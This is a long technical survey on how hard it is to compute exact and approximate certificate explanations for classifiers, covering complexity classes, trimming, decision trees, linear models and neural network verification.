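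The main negative result is that, from some fixed order on, finding the smallest certificate is as hard as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, no method can always find this certificate with a number of verifier calls that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

The published proof contains an error. It starts from a formula made of short combinations of variables, but also requires one of these combinations to contain every variable. The formula can therefore have only a fixed number of variables, which makes the problem easy. The theorem is still true, and a different construction proves it for order 3.

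The following puzzle is known to be this hard. We set n switches, then an opponent sets some others. We win if the switches match at least one combination on a given list, each of which specifies up to three settings. The problem is to decide whether we can choose settings that win whatever the opponent does.

To turn this into a question about certificates, we give each of our switches two features, "on" and "off", and each of the opponent's switches one feature. All features are 1 in the instance. The model starts at −½ and adds a point for each combination that holds. It also adds a point if both features of our first switch are 1, which ensures that the instance gets the output 1. It subtracts a large penalty for each of our switches whose features are both 0.

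Because of the penalty, a certificate of at most n features must contain exactly one feature for each of our switches. Choosing these features amounts to choosing our settings, and leaves none to fix the opponent's. The opponent can set all our other features to 0, so the chosen features are a certificate exactly when our settings always win. Each group in the model has at most three features.

### Two ways around the difficulty

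The groups in this construction overlap heavily. Refaeli and colleagues show that the smallest certificate is much easier to find if overlaps are limited. They merge groups linked by shared features into blocks, so that no feature belongs to two blocks. If every block is small, a verifier can bound the possible loss for each set of features that could be left free within a block. They then solve an optimization program to choose which features to leave free across all blocks, and tighten the bounds until the answer is certain.

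The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model's description. A round can still be slow because it calls a verifier and an optimization program, which both solve problems that are hard in the worst case. The method also doesn't help with the loan rule in the form above, where both groups contain N and merge into a single block of all four features.

For models with larger blocks, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that treats a feature appearing in several groups as if each group had its own copy, and lets the copies take different values. Suppose one group contributes −2 when a shared feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so we can safely leave the feature free. The stricter test rejects this because, with separate copies, both groups could contribute −2, for a total of −4. Every set that passes the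 test is a certificate, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than the smallest certificate.

In practice, the stricter test seems to make certificates only slightly larger. On two datasets with eight features, the smallest certificates found by exhaustive search had 0.6 and 1.3 features on average, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the stricter test. On a dataset with 20 features, the exhaustive search didn't finish for any of the 200 instances.

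Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets with models of order 2, mostly allowing numerical features to move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Using small blocks gave the shortest explanations on average on all nine datasets and was faster than both versions of trimming on seven. On HELOC, it kept an average of 4.6 of the 22 features and took 12 minutes, while trimming in a fixed order kept 12.1 and took 50 minutes. On the California house price dataset, trimming by sensitivity gave explanations of almost the same length in a fifth of the time. The stricter test was faster than trimming on eight datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four.

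One experiment let the numerical features take any value between the lowest and highest in the training data, which comes much closer to a full errorless certificate. It used the stricter test on a heart disease dataset with 13 features. The average explanation grew from 3.8 features to 8.0, and the average time from about two minutes to five, but the algorithm still solved 60 of the 61 instances. Trimming in a fixed order produced explanations averaging 7.0 features, but it solved only 51 instances and took 47 minutes on average.

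Computation time rises quickly with group size. On a bike rental dataset with small blocks, the average time rose from four minutes at order 2 to 15 minutes at order 3. At order 4, the algorithm produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of the instances. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%.

It is therefore worth checking whether a model needs interactions. On the heart disease data, models were 85.2% accurate with or without them. On the house price data, pairwise interactions raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9%, or to 87.8% when the blocks were kept small. Explaining a model without interactions took one to six seconds on average on the four datasets that Refaeli and colleagues compared.

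Developers who already have an ordinary neural network could use software to detect its most important interactions, then train an additive model that contains only those. On two medical datasets, this produced blocks of at most four features, and the algorithm explained every instance, taking about a minute on average. The replacement models were about three percentage points less accurate than the original networks (72.7% versus 75.3% for diabetes, and 83.6% versus 86.9% for heart disease). The certificates apply only to the replacement, so a hospital that kept using the original network would have no guarantee about its outputs.

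## How hard is exact certification when the model's full description is available?

Someone who has a model's full description isn't bound by the limits on queries. Opening a lock with 30 secret switches takes about a billion queries, but anyone with the wiring diagram can see which switches matter. Most models are much harder to read. A neural network's weights determine every output, but checking whether all inputs that share a given set of feature values get the same output can still take an enormous amount of computation.

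### P, NP and beyond

P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 pair comparisons, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying all groups of 300.

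The satisfiability problem is also in NP, because we can quickly check whether a given combination of values makes a formula true. It is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers strongly believe that no such algorithm exists, and so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Problems in coNP have short proofs for their "no" answers. One example is deciding whether a formula is true for every input, because a single counterexample proves that it isn't.

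An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. It also answers questions in coNP, because we can ask whether a counterexample exists. Some problems seem to stay hard even with this device. In the puzzle with the opponent's switches, we had to decide whether we could choose settings that win whatever the opponent does. The oracle can check whether one choice always wins, but we may have exponentially many choices. Problems of this kind form the class NP^NP, also written Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether an instance has a certificate of at most k features is one of them, since we choose the features to fix and the opponent chooses the values of the others.

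### Checking a certificate

Checking whether a set S is a certificate is a coNP problem, because a single counterexample proves that it isn't. Valiant observed in 1984 that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. Blanc and colleagues give a short proof in *Certification with an NP oracle*.

If there were a fast method of checking certificates for arbitrary models, P would equal NP, because we could use it to decide quickly whether a formula is true for every input. We would first evaluate the formula on any one input x. If it is false there, the answer is no. If it is true, we treat the formula as a classifier and check whether the empty set is a certificate for x, which is the case exactly when the formula is true for every input.

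### Finding a certificate of any useful length

An algorithm might avoid this problem by constructing certificates that are correct by design. Blanc and colleagues show that this is also impossible for arbitrary models unless P = NP, however much length we allow. Suppose an algorithm always returned an errorless certificate of at most Φ(C(f)) features, where Φ can grow as fast as we like. We could then decide whether any formula φ is satisfiable:

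1. Evaluate φ on one input. If it is true there, φ is satisfiable and we are done.
2. Otherwise, replace each variable of φ with the parity of its own block of ℓ new features, where ℓ is larger than Φ(0). The parity is 1 if an odd number of features in the block are 1. The result is the model f.
3. Run the algorithm on f and any instance, and look at the length of the certificate.

If φ is not satisfiable, f always outputs 0. The empty set then certifies every instance, so C(f) = 0 and the algorithm returns at most Φ(0) features.

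If φ is satisfiable, it is true on some inputs and false on others. Fixing fewer than ℓ features leaves at least one feature free in every block. Flipping that feature flips the block's parity, so the completions still produce every possible input to φ, and f can still output either 0 or 1. Every certificate therefore has at least ℓ features, which is more than Φ(0), so a certificate's length is enough to decide whether φ is satisfiable.

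With 100 variables and blocks of 100, f has 10,000 features. The algorithm only has to distinguish a model whose certificates need no features from one whose certificates need at least 100 for every instance, and even this is too hard. Blanc and colleagues also give a more efficient construction, in which the second model's certificates need a constant fraction of all its features.

### Where trimming gets stuck

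With an NP oracle, we can check whether a set of features is a certificate, meaning that their values guarantee the classifier's output. We can therefore shorten a certificate by going through its features and removing each one if the remaining ones still guarantee the output, which takes one oracle call per feature. For monotone models, the resulting certificate has at most C(f) features, where C(f) is the largest number of features that any input needs for a certificate. For other models, it can be exponentially larger than C(f).

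Suppose a program stores 1,024 yes/no entries and outputs the one selected by a ten-bit address. The address and the selected entry are always a certificate, so 11 features are enough for any instance, and C(f) = 11. Now take an instance in which all the entries are 1. Here the 1,024 entries are a certificate without the address, because the output is 1 wherever the address points. This certificate is minimal, since an entry that we leave free could be 0 and the address could select it. (Blanc and colleagues write that the entries form a minimal certificate whatever their values, but this is true only if they are all equal.)

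Trimming returns the 1,024 entries if it tries to drop the address bits first, and the 11 features if it tries the entries first. In the first case, every test is correct and no entry can be removed from the final set, so the procedure does not reveal that a certificate about a hundredth as long exists.

### Building a certificate with an oracle

Blanc and colleagues avoid this trap by looking for features that matter to the function as a whole. The first part of their algorithm ignores x* and finds a few features and values that make the output constant:

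1. Ask the oracle whether the function is constant. If it is, stop.
2. Draw random inputs in a balanced way. For each one, toss a coin to choose an output, then pick uniformly among all inputs that have this output.
3. For each feature, use these inputs to estimate its balanced influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the output.
4. Fix the feature with the highest estimate at 0 or 1, decided by another coin toss. Go back to step 1 with the function that remains.

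Step 2 also needs the oracle. Picking uniformly among all inputs with a given output is called uniform generation, and Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank showed in 2000 how to do it efficiently with an NP oracle.

Ordinary influence, which uses uniformly random inputs, fails for the lock with a million switches, 30 of them secret, as it did for the monotone lock. Flipping a secret switch changes the output for only about one input in 537 million, so no switch appears to matter in any realistic sample. In a balanced sample, half the inputs open the lock, and flipping any secret switch in one of those inputs shuts it. The secret switches therefore have a balanced influence of about 1/2, and the others have none.

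The two measures actually put the features in the same order. If p is the fraction of inputs with output 1, then

balanced influence = influence / (4p(1 − p))

and the divisor is the same for every feature. Ordinary influence would work just as well if we knew it exactly, but when p is close to 0 or 1 we can't estimate it accurately enough. A cleverer use of the estimates wouldn't solve this. Anyone can estimate ordinary influences by sampling, without an oracle, so an algorithm that needed nothing else would decide satisfiability by the argument with the blocks. Randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP efficiently, which is about as unlikely as P = NP.

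### Why few features are enough

Write k for C(f). The proof follows the total influence, which is the sum of the influences of all features and is at most k at the start. The 2005 inequality behind the algorithm for monotone models implies that the most influential feature always accounts for at least 1/k³ of the total. Fixing a feature at a random value removes its influence from the total, on average. If we always fix the most influential feature, the average total after d steps is therefore at most

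k (1 − 1/k³)^d

As we saw with sampling, each output of a function that isn't constant occurs on at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the inputs, so the function's total influence is at least roughly 2^(−k). Once the average total influence is far below this level, the function is almost certainly constant. This happens after on the order of k⁴ steps, and small errors in the estimates change only the constant factor.

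The fixed features are a certificate for some inputs, but may not be one for x*. As in the 2022 algorithm for monotone models, we therefore set them to their values in x* and repeat the first part on what remains, for at most 2k rounds. With high probability, the result is an errorless certificate for x* that has on the order of C(f)⁵ features. The algorithm doesn't require C(f) as an input.

In the program with 1,024 entries, each address bit has an influence of 1/2 and each entry has an influence of 1/1,024. The algorithm therefore starts with the address bits and collects about a dozen features in all.

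The general bound is much weaker. For C(f) = 10, the constants in the proof give a length of almost a million features, so for most models the bound is no better than the length of the trivial certificate. Blanc and colleagues report no experiments, and this number is not a good guide to the algorithm's usual performance. The theorem matters because it shows that finding certificates with a length polynomial in C(f) doesn't require the full power of NP^NP, although one might expect it to from their definition.

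### Short certificates for the given instance

C(f) depends on the instance that is hardest to explain. If x* has a certificate of two features, its owner will want one of about that length, even if other instances need thousands. The second theorem of Blanc and colleagues shows that no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary models. For every constant ε > 0, it is NP^NP-hard to distinguish between two cases:

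- x* has a certificate of at most k features
- every certificate for x* has more than k · n^(1−ε) features

(Here ε is a number in an exponent and is unrelated to exceptions.) The full set of n features is at most n times as long as the smallest non-empty certificate. According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor, even if oracle calls take no time, unless NP^NP is easier than researchers believe.

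This doesn't contradict the first theorem. In the hard cases C(f) is large, so the first algorithm may return a long certificate for x* and still satisfy its guarantee.

The proof starts from a game in which we set n switches, an opponent then sets n others, and a circuit determines who wins. If a setting of our switches wins against every reply, it still wins when we turn on more of them. The problem is to find the fewest switches we can turn on and still win against every reply. Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman proved in 2001 that it is NP^NP-hard to approximate this number within a factor of n^(1−ε).

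We can try to use the circuit as the model, with all 2n switches as features and all of them on in the instance. If we can win by turning on k of our switches, those k switches are a certificate. Conversely, any certificate that contains only our switches is a winning choice. But a certificate can also fix some of the opponent's switches, which may make it far shorter than any winning choice.

The proof therefore has to ensure that fixing any of the opponent's switches requires fixing many features. We could again replace each switch with the parity of a block of features, so that fixing the switch requires fixing the whole block. But the blocks would have to be longer than k · n^(1−ε), which would add so many features that the theorem would hold only for a factor of about the square root of the number of features.

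Blanc and colleagues instead use a disperser, a function that maps m features to the opponent's n settings. It can still produce every combination of settings as long as slightly more than n of the features remain free. With a construction by Gabizon and Shaltiel, m = 3n is enough.

If a certificate in the new model fixes fewer than about 2n of the opponent's 3n features, the opponent can still choose any settings, so our switches in the certificate must be enough on their own to win the game. If it fixes more, it already has more than n features, and no winning choice in the game needs more than n switches. A short certificate therefore exists only if we can win with few switches on. The model has only 4n features, so the factor n^(1−ε) is almost fully preserved.

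### Results by type of model

These theorems are about arbitrary circuits. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are for three types of model.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a certificate? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a certificate of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | NP^NP-complete |
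| Can changing at most k features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |

The results for decision trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may merge but no path tests a feature twice.

Exact certification is as hard for neural networks as for circuits because a neuron can act as a logic gate. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes a + b − 1 this way outputs "a and b". Since 1 − a gives "not a", a network can compute the same function as any circuit without being much larger. The theorem about the factor n^(1−ε) therefore applies to neural networks too.

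For a decision tree, a certificate only needs at least one feature from each of several groups, one group for every leaf with a different output. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, but a simple greedy method approximates it by repeatedly adding the feature that appears in the most uncovered groups. If the tree has 1,000 leaves with a different output, the resulting certificate is at most about 7.5 times as long as the smallest one. For real trees, the smallest certificate is often easy enough to find exactly, and Izza and colleagues did so for hundreds of instances per dataset.

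Bassan and colleagues report that later work found tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, to be similarly hard to explain exactly as neural networks. An ensemble of readable trees can therefore be much harder to explain exactly than any of its trees.

Barceló and colleagues treat the difficulty of these questions as a formal measure of interpretability. By this measure, trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks. A finer analysis also gives some evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. They don't claim that this is the right definition, and there is reason for caution because few people would call a linear classifier with 10,000 weights readable, even though an algorithm can explain it easily.

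### What solvers change

All these results concern the worst case. A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Every known solver is slow on some formulas, but many large formulas from real applications take little time. P and NP can differ even if solvers work well on the problems we care about, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity.

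In practice, a solver can serve as the NP oracle. Checking a certificate takes one call, and trimming it takes one call per feature, or 1,000 calls for a model with 1,000 features. Both tasks are feasible if the calls are fast, whatever their worst-case complexity.

The algorithm with balanced influence also needs only polynomially many calls, but the polynomial is large. With 1,000 features and the accuracy used in the proof, it would draw millions of random inputs for each feature it fixes, and each draw takes more calls. Blanc and colleagues mention ongoing work on making uniform generation practical with SAT solvers. Until the algorithm needs far fewer calls, trimming is the realistic choice, even though its result may be far too long.

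For the smallest certificate, the number of calls can itself grow exponentially. A common method alternates between two solvers. One proposes the smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far, and the other looks for an exception. Each exception adds the requirement that the certificate contain at least one feature on which the exception differs from x*. For the loan rule, f = N and (I or (E and G)), and the applicant who has all four features, the method might run as follows.

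| Round | Proposed set | Exception found | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | lacks only N | N |
| 2 | {N} | lacks I and E | I or E |
| 3 | {N, E} | lacks I and G | I or G |
| 4 | {N, I} | none | |

No single feature meets all three requirements, so {N, I} is a smallest certificate. On a large neural network, the second solver may still be finding new exceptions when time runs out. Even then, every certificate has to meet the requirements found so far, so they give a lower bound on its length.

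Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a similar situation in route planning. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Proving that no tour is shorter took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. But by June 2003 researchers knew that a better tour could save at most 69 units. A lender could likewise tell an applicant that an explanation has 12 conditions and that no errorless explanation has fewer than nine.

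The worst case has also improved. In October 2026 OpenAI published a subexponential-time algorithm for counting the solutions of formulas whose conditions each have at most a fixed number of variables. According to OpenAI, this disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company also released a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. For a classifier given as such a formula, we can check a certificate by fixing the certificate's features and counting the completions with output 1.

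This doesn't settle whether P = NP, since subexponential time can still be much longer than polynomial time. For example, 2^√n is subexponential, but with n = 10,000 variables it is 2^100, about 10^30 steps. Translating a neural network into such a formula also adds variables for its neurons, so if the network has many more neurons than features, the new algorithm may be no faster than trying every completion.

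### Two open problems

Blanc and colleagues posed two problems that still appear to be open in December 2026. One is whether an efficient algorithm with an NP oracle can always find a certificate whose length is proportional to C(f) rather than C(f)⁵. The 2026 paper by Kayal and colleagues instead studies how C(f) and its randomised and quantum versions relate to other measures of a function.

Computing C(f) is also hard. Confirming that C(f) is at most k means showing that, in every instance, some set of k features has values that guarantee the model's output. The requirement to check every instance adds a third layer of quantifiers to the two in NP^NP, but nobody has proved that the problem is that hard, and little is known about approximating C(f). An auditor who wants to certify by sampling needs a reliable bound on C(f), which the model's full description doesn't make easy to get. Even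 deciding whether C(f) is 0 is coNP-complete, because it means deciding whether the model always gives the same output.

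## Is an approximate explanation always easier to compute than an exact one?

An approximate explanation is not always easier to compute than an exact one. Every errorless certificate is also an ε-error certificate, so allowing exceptions can't make the task harder if any acceptable set of features will do. But people want short explanations, and the shortest set that meets a tolerance can be harder to find than the shortest set without exceptions. In a decision tree, even a minimal set is harder to find once we allow exceptions. Approximation saves computation if we also loosen another requirement, for example by letting the error slightly exceed the tolerance or letting the algorithm fail on a few instances.

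### Checking a tolerance means counting

A single exception refutes an errorless certificate. To refute an ε-error certificate at a tolerance of 5%, we have to show that more than 5% of the completions are exceptions. With 100 free features, that means more than 6 × 10^28 exceptions, far too many to list.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how hard approximate explanations are to compute when the model is a circuit. Checking whether a set of features meets a 5% tolerance is in the class PP, which contains questions such as whether a formula is true for more than half of all inputs. The check belongs to this class because adding features to the circuit can shift the threshold from 95% to one half.

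Deciding whether an instance has an ε-error certificate of at most k features is NP^PP-complete for any fixed tolerance above 0 and below 1. The NP part comes from choosing the features and the PP part from checking the choice. If no errors are allowed, the same question is NP^NP-complete. NP^PP contains NP^NP, because an oracle for PP can solve every problem in NP^NP efficiently, as Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991. Researchers believe that NP^PP is much larger. In the worst case, then, the question is probably harder to answer with a tolerance of one in a million than with a tolerance of zero.

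This difficulty comes only from near-ties, where the error is very close to the tolerance. Few people who accept 5% exceptions would object to 5.0001%, so Wäldchen and colleagues also study a version with some leeway. Suppose a checker must accept every set with an error of at most 5% and reject every set with an error above 6%, but may give either answer in between. About 22,000 random completions then give a correct answer with probability at least 2/3, however many features the model has, and repeating the test can make a mistake as unlikely as we like.

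With this leeway, checking an ε-error certificate is much easier than checking an errorless one and requires only query access. But choosing the features is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even with this leeway, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. With 10,000 features and α = 1/4, that factor is 1,000. Using a short weighted sum as the explanation instead doesn't help, since Koriche and colleagues show that finding the best one for a neural network is also NP^PP-hard.

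### Why trimming can stop too early

Counting is easy in a decision tree. A random completion reaches a leaf with probability 0 if the path to it conflicts with a fixed feature, and otherwise with probability 1/2^k, where k is the number of free features on the path. The error is the sum of these probabilities over the leaves with a different output, which can be computed in a single pass.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that ε-error certificates are harder to find in decision trees than errorless ones, so counting is not the only obstacle. One of its examples is a tree with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. In the instance being explained, all three features are 1, so the output is 1.

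| Features fixed | Completions | Exceptions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If we tolerate an error of 37.5%, the empty set is good enough. But if we start with all three features, dropping any one of them raises the error to 50%, so trimming stops immediately and returns three features when none are needed. The ten-bit message is a more extreme case, because at a 5% tolerance trimming keeps all ten bits, although the empty set has an error of just under 1%.

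Dropping one feature at a time is enough to reach a minimal set when an explanation must hold without exceptions. If exceptions are allowed, this procedure guarantees only a locally minimal set, meaning that no single feature can be removed without exceeding the error tolerance. The set is minimal only if no smaller set inside it meets the tolerance, and checking that directly means trying every such set.

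Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal ε-error certificate for a decision tree, unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a list of conditions on pairs of variables. The top of the tree selects a condition at random, and the rest checks whether it holds, so the tree's precision is the average share of conditions that hold. Freeing a variable can make some conditions more likely to hold and others less likely, depending on which other variables are free. Deciding whether some group of variables can be freed without lowering the average is as hard as finding a large set of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other.

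The theorem assumes that the tolerance is part of the input. Arenas and colleagues left open whether the problem is also hard for one fixed tolerance, such as 5%.

Trimming usually finds a minimal set on real decision trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were also minimal. Izza and colleagues therefore recommend settling for local minimality, and use sampling or approximate counting to extend the method to random forests and simple neural networks.

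The problem does not arise for monotone trees, although fixing more features can raise the error there too. In the loan example, f = N and (I or (E and G)), an approved applicant has a clean record and a high income but no job or guarantor. Fixing only the clean record, {N}, gives an error of 3/8. Fixing the lack of a job as well raises the error to 1/2, because the applicant can no longer qualify through a job and a guarantor.

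In a monotone model, features with the value 0 never help to explain an approval, so we can drop them. Fixing any remaining feature can then only lower the error. We can therefore find a minimal set by removing features one at a time until we can't remove another without exceeding the allowed error. Arenas and colleagues prove this for every monotone model whose approvals we can count efficiently.

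### Getting close to the smallest set

For a decision tree, finding the smallest acceptable set of features is NP-hard, whether or not the explanation allows exceptions. Checking a set takes polynomial time, so deciding whether an acceptable set of at most k features exists is in NP. A solver can therefore find the smallest size by binary search over k, which takes about ten calls for a model with 1,000 features. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) uses this approach.

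Each solver call is harder when we allow exceptions, because the formula must also encode a count of them. Arenas and colleagues wrote encodings for both versions. For 100 features, a limit of ten features and a tree with 1,000 nodes, their size bounds are about 2,000 variables and clauses without exceptions and 10 million with them, ignoring constant factors.

The difference is larger if we want a fast algorithm that gets close to the smallest set. When the explanation must hold for every input, the greedy method for decision trees always gets within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set.

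With exceptions, no such guarantee is possible. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that for every α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two cases:

- some set of at most n^α features has an error of at most α
- every set of fewer than n − n^α features has an error above 1 − α

For example, with 10,000 features and α = 1/4, either ten features are enough for an error of at most 25%, or even 9,989 features leave an error above 75%.

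The theorem assumes that satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one that takes roughly n^(log n) steps. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. The subexponential algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 doesn't by itself refute the assumption, since subexponential time can be far longer than quasi-polynomial time.

Kozachinskiy's hardness proof starts with a tree T that outputs 0 when all its features are 1, and adds many extra features. The new tree outputs 1 if T does, or if all the extra features are 1. Every feature of the instance is 1, so fixing all the extra features guarantees the output 1, but that explanation is very long. A short one exists only if fixing some of T's features at 1 and leaving the rest free makes T almost always output 1.

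This question would be trivial if exceptions weren't allowed. An errorless certificate stays errorless when more features are fixed, so we could fix all of T's features, see that T outputs 0, and conclude that no short certificate exists. When exceptions are allowed, some subset of T's features may work even though the full set doesn't, and finding that subset is the hard problem.

The search is easier to approximate if we limit the explanation to k features and minimise its error. When all completions have equal weight, every set of k features has the same number of completions, so the set with the fewest exceptions also has the lowest error. The number of exceptions, unlike their share, never rises as we fix more features. Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating probabilistic explanations via supermodular minimization*, use this to design greedy algorithms, which were an efficient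 alternative to constraint solvers in their experiments on decision trees. The strength of the approximation guarantee depends on how much the effect of fixing one feature varies with the other features fixed.

### Linear models and a threshold that can move

For a linear classifier, sorting the features finds the smallest errorless certificate. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) show in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that allowing exceptions can make the explanation much shorter. In one of their examples, the first of 1,000 features is worth 1,000 points, the others are worth one point each, and the model outputs 1 if the total is at least 1,250. For the instance that has every feature, an errorless certificate needs 251 features, the first and 250 others. If we allow exceptions, the first feature alone is enough, with an error far below one in a million, because the other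 999 features add about 500 points on average.

Finding the smallest set for an exact threshold is hard in general, even for linear models. To decide whether a set just meets the threshold, we may have to count how many combinations of the free features give a high enough total. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless one also exists for counting the solutions of any Boolean formula.

Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the threshold move within a margin, say between 94% and 96%:

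1. Pick a threshold at random within the margin.
2. Give each feature a score for how strongly its current value supports the output, and sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find how many of the top features are needed to reach the threshold, estimating the precision of each set from random completions.

Sorting works because each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so among sets of a given size, the one with the highest scores has the highest precision. Adding the next feature on the list also never lowers the precision. Features that support the output come first, and adding them can only help. Once they are all in the set, the precision is already 100%, because changing the remaining features, which count against the output, could only strengthen it.

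The random threshold makes near-ties unlikely. If the model has 1,000 features, binary search tests only about ten sets, so the threshold is unlikely to fall very close to the precision of any of them.

The running time is polynomial but large. With 500 features, a margin of ten percentage points either way and a 1% chance of failure, the formula in the paper requires more than 100 million completions for each set tested. Subercaseaux and colleagues say these settings require a lot of computation. The sorting argument also fails if some features are more likely to be 1 than others.

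Moving the threshold can also greatly change the length of the explanation. In some linear models, a tiny increase in the required precision makes the smallest set almost √n times as large. A lender that has promised at most 5% exceptions could keep its promise by aiming for just below 5%, but the explanation might be much longer than necessary.

Naive Bayes classifiers also add up a score for each feature, and Izza and Marques-Silva count the exceptions without sampling. Their method goes through the free features one at a time and records how many combinations produce each total. Many combinations share a total, so this usually takes far less work than listing every combination. The time grows with the size of the numbers, but the counting was fast in their experiments.

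In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues still described the result for linear models as the main positive result for ε-error certificates of guaranteed size.

### Failing on some instances

The hardness results concern algorithms that must succeed on every instance. In Kozachinskiy's construction, every extra feature of the hard instance equals 1. With 100 extra features, this is true of only about one input in 10^30, so an algorithm that may fail on 1% of random instances can ignore such inputs.

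The 2021 algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan avoids the exponential number of queries that finding short errorless certificates can require. But its length guarantee depends on the model's average certificate complexity, so an instance with a two-feature explanation may get a much longer one.

### Explaining the whole model

The problem also becomes easier if we ask which features determine the model's outputs in general. A set of features is then scored by its precision averaged over random inputs, as in the method of Koriche and Bounia. In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls when we add a feature, although the precision for a single instance can fall.

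To see why, suppose that after we fix some features at given values, a share p of the completions have the output 1. Two random completions then have the same output with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Fixing another feature never lowers the average precision, which is the chance that two random completions of the fixed features get the same output. If a fraction p of the completions get output 1, this chance is p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the completions into two groups, and because the expression is convex in p, its average over the two groups is at least as high as before. For the tree that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three features are 1, the average precision rises from 53% with no features fixed to 56% with one, 62.5% with two and 100% with all three.

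Trimming therefore works again, and Bassan and colleagues show that it finds a minimal set for the whole model in polynomial time if the model is a decision tree and its features are independent. If the distribution consists of the rows of a fixed dataset, trimming takes polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including neural networks. Finding a minimal set for a single instance remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm also finds a set for the whole model whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, where the constant depends on the dataset and the model.

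The result for neural networks is limited because it avoids the hard counting by considering only the inputs in the dataset. The explanation also addresses a different question, since its average precision can be high even when its error for a single applicant is large, as it was for {N, I} in the loan example.

Allowing exceptions is more useful for explaining a whole model than for explaining a single instance. Without exceptions, the only minimal set for a whole model contains every feature that ever affects the output, which for the loan rule means all four. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives an efficient way to find these features in a decision tree, but the list is often too long to explain much.

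### Exact and approximate explanations compared

The table assumes all completions have equal weight. "Efficient" means polynomial time, and the hardness results rely on the usual assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

| Model and access | Task | No exceptions | At most a fraction ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit or neural network, full description | Check a set | coNP-complete | Harder (PP); easy by sampling with leeway |
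| Circuit or neural network, full description | Find a minimal set | One solver call per feature | Trimming needs counting and can stop too early |
| Circuit or neural network, full description | Decide whether k features are enough | NP^NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Decision tree, full description | Check a set | Efficient | Efficient |
| Decision tree, full description | Find a minimal set | Efficient | NP-hard |
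| Decision tree, full description | Find the smallest set | NP-hard, but greedy search gets within a logarithmic factor | NP-hard, even to approximate usefully |
| Monotone decision tree, full description | Find a minimal set | Efficient | Efficient |
| Linear classifier, full description | Find the smallest set | Efficient | Hard at an exact threshold; efficient if the threshold can move |
| Any model, queries only | Find a short set | Exponential in C(f) in the worst case | Efficient for most instances, with length tied to the model's average |
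| Decision tree, full description | Find a minimal set for the whole model | Efficient, but often nearly all features | Efficient |

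## Can errorless certificates be computed for neural networks?

Researchers can compute errorless certificates for small neural networks, mostly image classifiers, if the free features may change only slightly. On larger networks the certificates are still exact, but they fix most of the image because the software can no longer determine which pixels are unnecessary. The largest network in the experiments below has 17 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

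### One verifier call per feature

The standard method is the trimming procedure from the loan example, with a verifier checking each step. We free a feature only if the verifier proves that no completion can then change the output. If every check is conclusive, one pass gives a minimal certificate, because an exception found at one step remains possible after more features are freed.

The procedure takes one call per feature, so it takes 784 calls for an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1,024 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. Refaeli and colleagues describe the procedure as the typical approach for neural networks, though the result can depend strongly on the order of the features.

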